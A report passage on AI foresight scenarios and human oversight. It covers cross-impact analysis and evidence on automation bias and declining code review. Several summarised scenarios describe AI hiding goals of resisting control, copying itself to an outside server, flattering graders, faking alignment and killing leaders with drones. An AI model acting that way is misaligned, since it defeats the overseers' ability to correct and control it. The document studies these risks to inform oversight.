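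The capability axis used in 2023 also covered oversight. At the low end, AI answered requests "with human oversight", and at the high end it could act without human input and set its own goals. An analyst using that axis could not easily place a highly capable system that people supervised closely.

The 2026 axes divide the subject differently. Security covers whether AI stays under human control. Adoption covers both how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it, although one can easily be high while the other is low. A hospital might use AI in every department but have a doctor decide every case, or use it only to schedule appointments but let it do so on its own.

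As a result, the scores can hide differences in human oversight, which matter most here. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both get a 4 for Adoption, but people stay in the loop for most tasks only in Augmented Growth. In Take-Off, they are out of the loop for most cognitive work and approve the remaining big decisions almost automatically.

These two scenarios differ on Security, with scores of 5 and 1, but the Security score can't replace a measure of oversight. Transformation Economy scores 4, even though people there are also out of the loop for most cognitive tasks. Labour displacement happens to match oversight better, since the two scenarios with the highest scores are the two in which people are out of the loop. But it doesn't determine how much oversight there is. An agency could dismiss most of its caseworkers and give the rest enough time to read a well-chosen sample, or it could keep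 them all and have them sign everything unread.

To study oversight with this set, analysts could split Adoption into two axes, one for how widely organisations use AI and another for how well people can examine and correct it. That would raise the number of extreme combinations from 64 to 128. The analysts would also have to decide whether and under what conditions widespread use and strong oversight can go together.

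### Adding up the influences

Pairwise elimination treats two outcomes as either compatible or incompatible. In practice, one outcome can influence another strongly or weakly, and the influence may be mostly in one direction. For example, a law that makes companies pay for their AI's mistakes could strongly encourage them to check it, while more checking might do little to change the law.

In cross-impact methods, which date from 1968, experts judge such influences one by one. Early versions used these judgements to calculate which scenarios were probable, but critics objected that the judgements could not support such elaborate calculations. *Cross-impact balances* (Weimer-Jehle, 2006) set out a simpler approach. ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where it originated, recommends it in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* for subjects that people understand only qualitatively but that are too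 complicated to work through in their heads. Analysts usually apply it to energy, climate and sustainability.

Weimer-Jehle (2009) explains the procedure in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*. Analysts choose several factors and give each a few possible states. Experts then score how each state of one factor directly affects each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a combination of states, one per factor, the analysts add up the scores that those states give to every possible state of each factor. The combination is consistent if each factor's chosen state has a total at least as high as any of its alternatives.

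In symbols, a combination z is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l that j could take:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the combination, and Cᵢⱼ is the score for the effect of a state of i on a state of j. The left side adds up the support for the state that j is in, and the right side adds up the support for the alternative.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who may agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, and who influence one another to different degrees. Of the 243 possible combinations of opinion, only two are consistent. In one, all five are indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both cases, which someone looking only at pairs could easily miss because neither directly influences the other.

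#### A small example about checking AI

Suppose analysts want to know whether a world in which people rarely check AI could sustain itself. They choose three factors with two states each: the AI's reliability (high or low), how often people check its decisions (rarely or frequently), and liability, meaning how readily the law makes an organisation pay for its AI's mistakes (strict or light). All the scores are invented:

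| Effect of… | Rare checks | Frequent checks | Strict liability | Light liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Low reliability | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Strict liability | −3 | +3 | – | – |
| Light liability | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Rare checks | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| Frequent checks | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The analysts assume that when AI makes few mistakes, organisations see less need to check it and lawmakers see less need for tough rules. Strict liability gives organisations a strong reason to check, while light liability gives them a reason, though a weaker one, to skip checks and save money. When checks are rare, there is some demand for strict liability, because people want compensation from a company that does not review its own decisions. Checking and liability do not affect reliability, which can be high or low because it depends on engineering, which is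 outside the model.

Take high reliability, rare checks and light liability. Rare checks receive +2 from high reliability and +1 from light liability, a total of +3, against −3 for frequent checks. Light liability receives +2 from high reliability and −1 from rare checks, a total of +1, against −1 for strict liability. Both factors are in the state with the higher total, so the combination is consistent. The same sums for all eight combinations give:

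| Reliability, checks, liability | Rare / frequent | Strict / light | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High, rare, light** | +3 / −3 | −1 / +1 | **Yes** |
| High, rare, strict | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | No |
| High, frequent, light | +3 / −3 | −2 / +2 | No |
| High, frequent, strict | −1 / +1 | −2 / +2 | No |
| Low, rare, light | −1 / +1 | +3 / −3 | No |
| Low, rare, strict | −5 / +5 | +3 / −3 | No |
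| Low, frequent, light | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 | No |
| **Low, frequent, strict** | −5 / +5 | +2 / −2 | **Yes** |

The two remaining scenarios are a low-oversight world, in which reliable AI runs with few checks and light liability, and a world in which unreliable AI faces frequent checks and strict liability. The low-oversight scenario is less secure than it looks, because light liability scores only +1 against −1 for strict liability.

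#### Changing one score

Now suppose an expert on public opinion joins the group and argues that unchecked AI would cause more anger than the others expect. The group raises the effect of rare checks on strict liability from +1 to +3 and lowers their effect on light liability from −1 to −3. In the low-oversight world, light liability now receives +2 from high reliability and −3 from rare checks. Its total is −1, against +1 for strict liability, so the combination is no longer consistent. If the group had changed the effects only to +2 and −2, the two options would have tied and the combination would have remained consistent.

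No other combination with high reliability takes its place. If the analysts keep moving whichever factor is in the wrong state, they go round in a circle:

1. Rare checks lead to strict liability.
2. Strict liability leads to frequent checks.
3. With frequent checks in place, the demand for strict liability fades, and high reliability favours a return to light liability.
4. Light liability and high reliability lead back to rare checks.

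Weimer-Jehle calls such a loop a cyclic attractor. It resembles a familiar pattern in regulation, in which a scandal leads to rules that politicians relax once things have been quiet for a while. The loop does not forecast that pattern, because its steps come from the calculation and have no dates. But planners who kept only consistent combinations would be left with the world of unreliable AI and frequent checks. They might conclude that rare checking could never happen, when in the loop it happens repeatedly but doesn't last.

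Analysts can deal with doubtful scores by varying them on purpose. Ross and Ross (2026) attach a confidence level from 1 to 5 to every score in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer-reviewed. They then run the analysis many times with randomly altered scores, altering the doubtful ones more. They can also report how often a scenario stays consistent when they alter scores across the whole table.

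Their method helps show how fragile the low-oversight world is. They give a score with the lowest confidence a standard deviation of 1.5. If the original +1 were that uncertain and normally distributed, it would exceed 2 about one time in four, and the low-oversight world would fail each time. At the highest confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score would almost never exceed 2.

#### What the sums leave out

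Random changes to the scores would not reveal a mistake in the choice of factors. In the example, the analysts assumed that people respond to the AI's actual reliability, but people may trust an unreliable system. If nobody could tell an unreliable system from a reliable one, low reliability would have the same effects as high reliability. With the original scores, the consistent worlds would then both have rare checks and light liability, one with reliable AI and the other with unreliable AI. The world with unreliable AI is more dangerous, and the first version of the model excluded it because the analysts assumed that people would notice the unreliability.

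A larger model could include both actual and perceived reliability, but experts would have more to score. Ross and Ross, who studied Germany's energy transition, used 15 factors with three states each. A computer can handle the resulting 14 million-plus combinations, but someone has to supply 1,890 scores. They simulated the experts with a language model, partly because the cost of consulting real ones limits how many factors a small project can include.

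They also caution that a consistent combination may not make a coherent story. The sums can show that rare checks and light liability support each other, but a writer still has to explain how a country came to have both, who objected and why they lost.

A more serious objection applies to risk assessment. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a problem there, because risk estimates should err on the high side. In the original example, the analysts discarded the scenario in which AI is unreliable and people rarely check it, and did not estimate its likelihood. A ministry might reasonably leave that scenario out of a small set for discussion, but leaving it out of an estimate of how many people the system could harm would be much harder to defend.

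## What do these futures look like, and what do they take for granted?

Scenario writers have to explain why a manager who used to read an AI system's recommendations now approves them unread, because a consistent set of scores does not provide the reason. They have given very different explanations.

Three of the five narratives in the Government Office for Science's 2026 set deal with this directly. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*, which the Canadian government's foresight organisation published in February 2026, contains four short scenarios with comics and invented documents. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five longer ones for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and gave each of them two endings. Media Evolution's *Facilitating Decision-making and Governance*, from August 2022, retells a future that a workshop group developed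 in Sweden. Six of these futures compare as follows:

| Future | Who decides | What people still check | Why they stopped checking the rest | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation Economy (UK, 2030) | AI agents, which run whole projects | High-level strategy | AI rarely errs and costs less than staff, and competitors use it | Asset owners and a few skilled professionals gain; displaced office workers lose |
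| Take-Off (UK, 2030) | AI agents, with the leading system hiding its goals | Strategic decisions, but only in name | They struggle to understand the recommendations | Asset owners and the US gain; most workers and middle powers lose |
| Take-off (Brussels, 2030) | AI systems, which run whole organisations | Leaders approve recommendations | They learned that the AI was nearly always right | Most people gain in one ending and lose their freedom in the other |
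| AI everywhere all at once (Canada, about 2035) | AI systems in homes, workplaces and public spaces | Some people try to control who gets their data | They often do not know that AI is involved | AI companies gain; people without a good AI agent lose |
| Trusted adviser (Sweden, 2042) | People, on AI's advice | They choose among the AI's alternatives | AI weighs more factors than a person can | Organisations that use AI gain; authoritarian governments lose |
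| Augmented Growth (UK, 2030) | People, who direct teams of AI agents | Outputs, strategy and working relationships | For most tasks, they have not stopped | Most workers who use AI gain; some lower-skilled jobs get worse |

### Approving what usually turns out right

In Transformation Economy, AI systems can do most of a remote worker's job from 2029, and they generally act as their operators intend. Firms built around AI take business from slower ones, which pushes the rest to accept legal risks they had been avoiding. People keep final approval of high-level strategy but override the AI "less and less", and their influence over decisions gradually shrinks without any accident or takeover. The Government Office for Science expects people to lose more power by 2040 as they delegate more key decisions, even if the systems remain secure.

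The visible harm is economic. Only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, many of which pay less, and much of the profit goes overseas.

The declining number of overrides is harder to interpret because, like the 99.95 per cent agreement at the benefits agency with nominal oversight, it could mean either that people have stopped reading or that the AI makes few mistakes. The narrative leaves this open, so anyone using it to study oversight would have to choose an explanation.

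Özcan and colleagues describe more fully how the habit forms. In 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies have to supervise teams of agents because the agents make mistakes. By September 2027, the researchers spend most of their time reading logs of experiments that the agents ran overnight. When a researcher suggests an idea, the agent often replies that it has already tested it. In 2028, senior engineers defer to Pantheon, the AI at an invented company called FrontierAI, and the chief executive begins asking it for strategic advice. People elsewhere still overrule such systems in 2029, believing they can do better. By 2030, most have learned that they can't, and an organisation's human leaders mainly approve what its AI recommends.

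This account is more convincing than a general claim that people came to trust AI, because it includes people who resisted and found they were wrong. But they could learn only from decisions whose results showed up quickly. A company could not learn much from a year of good quarterly results about a recommendation that will cause harm in 2040.

The Swedish future is gentler. In the 2030s, most organisations use AI to support decisions, and those that do perform better. By 2042, AI is a trusted adviser that offers alternatives and shows what each would lead to, drawing on indigenous knowledge and on sensors that track human and planetary health. People still choose, but the AI lists the options and calculates their consequences, so a bad option that looks good on the list could easily get through. The advice appears in speech bubbles in the air that vanish once read, so nobody could later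 compare it with what happened.

### Approving what nobody can follow

In the UK's Take-Off scenario, people also approve strategic decisions, but they "almost always rubber-stamp" recommendations they struggle to understand. During training, the leading system acquired goals of resisting control and gaining influence, and its operators did not notice. The United States and China are racing each other, so officials dismiss safety concerns and give the system control over critical infrastructure.

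People do check this system, and a leaked memo suggests that they noticed it trying to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each repair seems to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque to verify. Hiring more reviewers would therefore achieve little, because they would see the same reassuring evidence and report to the same people, who do not want to slow down.

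In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, checks on AI deteriorate while people are still carrying them out. In 2026, agents learn to describe experimental results as "very promising" because researchers like to hear that. Other AI systems often do the grading, and they reward flattery too. A year later, a small team at FrontierAI becomes uneasy because the models almost never break a rule. The company's lie detectors cannot resolve the team's doubts because they use older models as a baseline, and those models may have learned the same tricks. Researchers who ask questions get late security clearances and poor performance reviews.

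The story then divides. In "The Cognitive Revolution", AI systems broadly serve human welfare, although some also divert resources to mathematical problems they have come to enjoy. People are healthier and richer, and most countries pay a basic income. In "Loss of Control", most of the advanced systems had only pretended to share human goals. In 2032, drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within a day. The AI systems' own goals conflict, and they agree to build a successor that combines those goals. By 2196, only 220 million people remain, living comfortably in enclaves they cannot leave.

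Both endings start from the same situation in 2030. A chief executive approving the AI's recommendations that year would have seen the same excellent results in either, which would have justified the same confidence. Comparing the endings is more useful to a planner than the drones are, because it shows that a good track record cannot rule out that a system is behaving well only until it has enough power.

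### Not knowing there is anything to check

In these stories, somebody is at least supposed to approve the AI's decisions. In the Canadian scenario "AI everywhere all at once", people are subject to AI decisions almost everywhere they go, often without knowing it. Individuals, businesses and governments find AI nearly impossible to avoid. Many people have accepted the end of privacy, and AI agents may quietly favour the companies that made them.

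Knowing more would not necessarily help. Policy Horizons Canada illustrates the scenario with an invented school's website for parents. A mother can watch her eleven-year-old son on live video, see his biometric data and compare his fidgeting with the class average. The school has sent 463 messages, the latest about a 14-minute trip to the bathroom, and 278 requests for follow-up, of which only 12 are complete. She can see far more of her son's day than parents can now, but she could not act on all of it.

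"Algorithms in the shadows" combines widespread AI with poor reliability. Organisations use AI because it is cheap and easy, and they ignore its errors and biases. The invented cross-impact table in the last section excluded this combination, but the Canadian writers say it could last because organisations benefit from ignoring these problems and the people harmed often don't know that an AI was involved.

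One of the comics shows how this might work. A woman with a good job and good credit has applied for 22 flats, and each landlord has rejected her at once. Her current landlord's software, which shares tenants' data with other landlords, lowered her score after its cameras recorded a man entering at night. He was probably her brother, who looks after her son while she works. The screen that rejects her has an "Override" button, but landlords have little reason to press it because they never find out when they have turned away a good tenant.

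A third Canadian scenario, "Wired for connection", adds social pressure. People let personal AI agents judge whom they should meet, and some look down on anyone who doesn't use one. Daphne introduces herself to a man in a pub without having an agent arrange it. He leaves, and his agent messages her to say that her refusal to use AI makes him doubt she could sustain a healthy relationship. Some people in this world delegate because they trust their agents, but others may do it to avoid being treated like Daphne.

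### Too fast to check, or too costly to stop

Two of the other endings by Özcan and colleagues remove different parts of oversight. In "Hot War", the United States and China have largely automated their military command, and retaliatory strikes launch within seconds because waiting for a person to decide would take too long. An officer might fully understand a strike an hour later, but by then it would be too late to stop it.

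In "Silicon Blackmail", three American companies supply AI that businesses cannot do without. When the European Union proposes stricter rules on data, the companies warn that they might have to reduce or withdraw their service, and the EU weakens the rules. Several American states then back down over plans to audit AI used in hiring and lending. Employees still supervise AI at work because it is not fully reliable, and officials know what they would like to change. But governments can no longer insist on changes, because they could not bear the consequences if the companies left.

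### Futures in which people keep checking

Augmented Growth is the most useful contrast with Transformation Economy because the Government Office for Science describes the AI in both futures in almost the same words. The systems have the same abilities and make errors rarely enough that people trust them. But people stay in the loop for most tasks in Augmented Growth and leave it in Transformation Economy, so capability and trust alone cannot explain the difference.

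The office says that people stay in the loop for social, legal and practical reasons, including a shortage of computing power. Companies cannot get enough computing power to automate everything they want to, so they must choose where to use AI. This shortage is a weak foundation for human oversight because it lasts only until someone builds more data centres. The office warns that the reasons for keeping people in the loop may stop applying to more and more occupations by 2040.

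The checks may also be getting worse. In Augmented Growth, many workers are losing their cognitive skills, and some rely so heavily on AI that they struggle when it fails. They can still review an output, but their review may have little value, so an organisation's oversight could become nominal without any change to its rules.

"Automation's ripples and riptides", the last of the Canadian scenarios, shows what it can be like to check an AI's work. Close to midnight, a man still has a few hundred cases to review by hand because customers have complained about the AI's mistakes. He calls the work important but boring, and everyone expects him to keep up with the machine. Policy Horizons Canada points out that when a person must review an AI's outputs, the AI works only as fast as the reviewer. Managers therefore have an incentive to reduce the reviewing.

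In "A Bright Winter", one of the endings by Özcan and colleagues, AI progress stalls and checking the AI's work becomes a normal part of people's jobs. Doctors learn to cross-check an AI's diagnosis, and most people have time to adapt. This is perhaps the easiest way to preserve oversight, but nobody can choose it because it depends on a technical limit.

Participants in a UNESCO workshop looked further ahead. Ludovika University of Public Service's *UNESCO World Futures Day 2025* (2025) describes the workshop as an attempt to outline the roles of machines and people in public administration over the coming decades. It drew on the SPARK alliance, which brings together schools of public administration and research institutes from more than 60 countries. Digital Watch's *Civil servants and AI will work together in 2050* lists the four resulting scenarios:

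- Human-centred administrations strengthen public trust.
- Algorithmic bureaucracies concentrate on oversight.
- Agentic administrations include AI systems that act semi-autonomously.
- Data-eroded administrations have to improve the way they manage poor-quality data.

Civil servants in 2050 would spend more time on ethical reasoning and on interpreting automated processes, with AI as a "co-worker". Digital Watch does not explain why checking might decline in any of these futures or who would lose if it did, and its headline presents a set of possibilities as a forecast. But in the data-eroded future, an official could read every file carefully and still approve the wrong decision because the records are wrong, a problem that the longer narratives mostly overlook.

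### Assumptions the writers declare

Media Evolution states its assumptions most openly. Its story assumes that countries, governments and human-led organisations continue much as they are, that people remain in charge and that they will fight for democracy. It also assumes that every country and institution has equitable access to AI, that people trust it, that there is enough data, that nobody has merged with a machine and that AI is "ready and willing" to help. The story departs from the assumption that countries and governments continue much as they are, because authoritarian regimes collapse amid civil wars and decentralised democratic communities have spread across the globe by the 2050s.

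The Government Office for Science deliberately leaves UK government policy interventions out of its scenarios, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. In Transformation Economy, Britain has recession-level unemployment and large protests, and AI is the decisive political issue, yet the government does nothing about it. The scenario is a reasonable starting point for testing policies, though it would be implausible as a forecast.

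The rule does not apply to other countries. In Take-Off, the US government has partnered with the leading American companies and controls access to their best systems. The office does not keep the UK out completely either. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, have agreed safety standards for the most capable AI, and legal considerations help to keep people in the loop. So the future with the most human oversight is also one in which governments have done a good deal. A minister comparing it with Transformation Economy could easily attribute the difference in oversight to labour markets instead.

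The office assumes that better AI will spread further, and says that the world could move from one scenario into another. Each narrative also ends with an outlook to 2040, which indicates that none of these end states is stable.

Özcan and colleagues list assumptions at the start of each scenario. In the take-off scenario, they assume that AI can improve its own successors, that huge investments in computing pay off, that the American and Chinese governments back their leading companies, and that the race between them overrides safety. Most of the plot depends on the first assumption, so a reader who rejects it need not read further.

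The Centre for Future Generations built its set of scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the set manageable, not because it considered such futures unlikely. The numbers of good and bad endings therefore don't show which are more probable. The Centre's *The future of AI*, which introduces the scenarios, also states that none of them is a business-as-usual future.

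### Assumptions they leave unstated

None of the centre's nine factors measures how closely people check AI. The centre considered rapid adoption as a factor but treated it as a consequence of others, such as what AI can do and how developers compete. People's decision to stop checking is added only when someone writes the story, and by then it can look like an inevitable result of the technology. Comparing Transformation Economy with Augmented Growth suggests that it isn't inevitable, since the same AI leads to a different arrangement in each.

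Courts and elections are also surprisingly durable in these futures. "Algorithms in the shadows" is meant to show a world where people feel powerless to correct mistakes, yet one of its invented documents is a letter from an insurer that has settled a class action over its faulty AI. The company refunds the customer $8,634.74, deletes his data and accepts outside audits. Evidently, someone could still learn enough about the system to sue. In "Loss of Control", countries hold emergency elections after the drone attacks, although the AI systems can already manipulate or replace whoever wins. The SPARK workshop assumed there would be a civil service in 2050. If courts or civil services came to depend on AI, they might be much less able to check it.

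Trust in AI is uneven in Transformation Economy. Managers approve AI recommendations while crowds outside protest against AI. Transformation Economy doesn't explain why the managers don't share the crowds' distrust. Some managers have presumably seen colleagues lose their jobs, and they might therefore read recommendations more closely or reject a few on principle. Competition may leave them no choice but to approve, but then they would be acting under pressure rather than out of trust, and a change in the law could remove that pressure.

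The same future has an unstable end state because companies in many sectors have almost stopped hiring beginners, while demand for experienced experts has held. The Government Office for Science notes that this causes labour shortages as the experts leave, but does not connect it with oversight. Those experts are also the people most able to recognise a bad recommendation. If someone needs ten years of practice to judge an AI's legal strategy, a firm that stops training lawyers in 2029 will begin to run short of competent reviewers by the late 2030s, even if it still wants them.

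Most of the later writers dropped the assumption of equal access, so it is less of a hidden problem. The UK set treats access as one of its main uncertainties, and Policy Horizons Canada expects people with poor AI agents, or none, to have a worse experience of public spaces and services. But Policy Horizons Canada does share, without stating it, another of Media Evolution's assumptions, that AI has no aims of its own. In its scenarios, the harm comes from bad data, careless organisations, self-interested companies and software that takes people too literally. These cover many plausible problems, but a department using only this set would never have to consider the system in Take-Off.

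### The trusted adviser without equal access

The Swedish future of 2042 assumes equal access, and an invented example that removes only that assumption shows how much it can matter. Two towns share a river. Norrby, upstream, pays for the best AI adviser, which uses data from thousands of sensors. Söderby, downstream, can afford only an older adviser that uses data from a few dozen.

Norrby's adviser recommends a higher embankment and calculates that it would increase Söderby's flood risk by 1 per cent. Söderby's adviser puts the increase between 0 and 20 per cent. That range includes Norrby's figure, so Söderby's councillors can neither confirm nor refute it. They ask to see the reasoning, but the advice disappeared once Norrby's council had read it. After losing several disputes like this, they stop objecting and accept whatever figures Norrby sends.

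People still run both towns, the AI is willing to help, and Norrby may have good reason to trust it. In Söderby, however, two assumptions have failed besides equal access, because the town lacks data and its councillors never came to trust the AI. They could not afford to properly check decisions that affect whether their streets flood, so they stopped checking and have lost the ability to do it.

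The remedy changes as well. In the original story, a town worried about relying too much on its adviser could compare past advice with results, if it kept a record. In this version, Norrby's record might look excellent because the errors happen downstream, where few sensors would detect them. Söderby would gain more from access to Norrby's data, or from an adviser that both towns paid for and could question.

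## What would make people stop checking AI decisions?

In the narratives, people stop checking AI because it rarely errs, because review is slow and expensive, because their competitors have stopped, or because they can no longer judge the work. Researchers have recently gathered evidence on all four explanations, much of it from programmers. Programmers' tools record every change to the code, who approved it and whether anyone commented, so researchers can measure checking directly. But programmers can test a program before relying on it and undo a change that goes wrong. A benefits office can't easily do either, so findings about code may not apply there.

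### When checks almost never find anything

People who check a reliable system spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. Eventually they may look less carefully and miss the rare mistake.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested how well people check the actions of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The agent used to ask permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped checking. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused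 it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The reliability explanation predicts this fall, but tiredness could also cause it. The testers had no code of their own at stake, but even if people were twice as careful with their own code, they would miss nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it was arguing for an automated check to replace the requests.

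Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presented for approval. A plan is easier to disagree with than a single command, which may mean little by itself. The same people can apparently approve commands by reflex and still think hard about what they want the agent to do.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was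 wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these results can't be used to predict what would happen in a hospital.

Other experiments found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they made this mistake. Committing to an answer first may have made participants less likely to defer, which would support the careful benefits agency's practice of hiding the system's decision from its reviewers.

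*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in a real clinical setting, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which is some reassuring evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors and the chatbot usually agreed, so the comparison does not show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

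### More work than anyone can read

AI can produce work faster than people can review it. An organisation must then find more reviewers, slow the AI down or review less.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

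| Share of pull requests with… | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that people reviewed rose even though the percentage fell. For every 100 earlier pull requests, people reviewed 89 and left 11. At the later volume, they would review about 211 out of 310 and leave 99. The number of human reviews therefore more than doubled, while the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

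The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which paid for AI tools without usage limits, so its experience is probably closer to an upper bound than an average.

Public software projects show a similar change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined projects from 224 organisations. The share of code changes with no visible AI use that received a formal human review stayed at about 80 per cent. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of their early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36 per cent for changes with visible AI use.

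The comment rate may have fallen because reviewers are spreading the same effort over more code. The typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 per cent as the rate fell. If reviewers had written as many comments as before on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35 per cent of its earlier level.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Adding an explanation does not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

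*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. Interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because there is more to review, but the survey gave no sign that it solves this problem. One reason may be that developers also need to check the AI's comments, which 89 per cent reported doing.

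### Pressure from competitors

If checking AI decisions makes a firm slower or more expensive than its rivals, its managers may check less even when they think checking is worthwhile. This explanation is the hardest of the four to test because researchers cannot assign competitors to firms at random.

The best survey evidence concerns pressure on employees. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries on behalf of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which helped fund the work. Half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, and two in three reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. The two answers may be connected, but the survey cannot establish that one caused the other, and it relies on what people were willing to admit.

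He and colleagues could attribute only about a 10 per cent rise in output to the announcement of the new target at the company they studied. Output rose much more as individual developers gained experience with AI. The target counted accepted changes and ignored how carefully anyone had reviewed them, so human review declined without a manager having to decide that it should. A firm under competitive pressure could easily lose oversight in the same way, by measuring output and letting review decline.

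AI companies have a particularly strong incentive to remove delays because they use AI to build its successors. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Statements like these are evidence of what some staff do, but not of how common the practice is or whether competition is the reason for it.

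### Losing the ability to judge

People who let AI do their work may lose the skill to judge the results, and beginners may never learn it. Unlike the other explanations, this one allows that people could check just as often but catch fewer mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in Poland that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI to find growths. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But the researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

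Experiments with programmers provide stronger evidence about cause, though over a shorter period. Bodkin and colleagues summarise randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code, all of which reviewers need, without making the developers significantly faster on average. But they might have caught up later, and someone who already knows a library has less learning to miss.

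In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, more than three-quarters of students had at some point felt unable to complete their work without AI. This doesn't prove that they had lost the ability to do it. But the radiology experiment suggests why losing or lacking expertise would matter. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers got far more mammograms right than the others did.

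### Liability and legal duties

Liability could keep people checking AI decisions by giving someone a reason to care about mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Those experiments studied individuals, whereas a company facing lawsuits might hire more reviewers, or it might buy insurance or accept occasional payouts as a business expense.

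Who is liable for errors can affect whether people keep checking AI decisions. Making the caseworkers in the nominal-oversight agency liable for every signature would frighten them without giving them time to read 200 files a day. Bodkin and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they cannot understand or control. If the agency were liable instead, its managers would have to weigh the cost of errors against the cost of more staff.

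The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that affect people's safety, health or fundamental rights. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to stay aware of. However, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, it does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

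The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments which took effect in July postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Organisations could use the extra time to prepare, or they could settle into habits that the law will then have to reverse. A scenario set in 2030 should allow for both possibilities.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding duty for AI developers. In their "comprehension audits", independent experts would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the developer would have to pause any release that depended on that work. If staff failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed on only 5 per cent, the same chance would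 require 90 audits. The audits would test understanding directly, which a signature cannot do, but developers have yet to try them.

### Use can grow while trust falls

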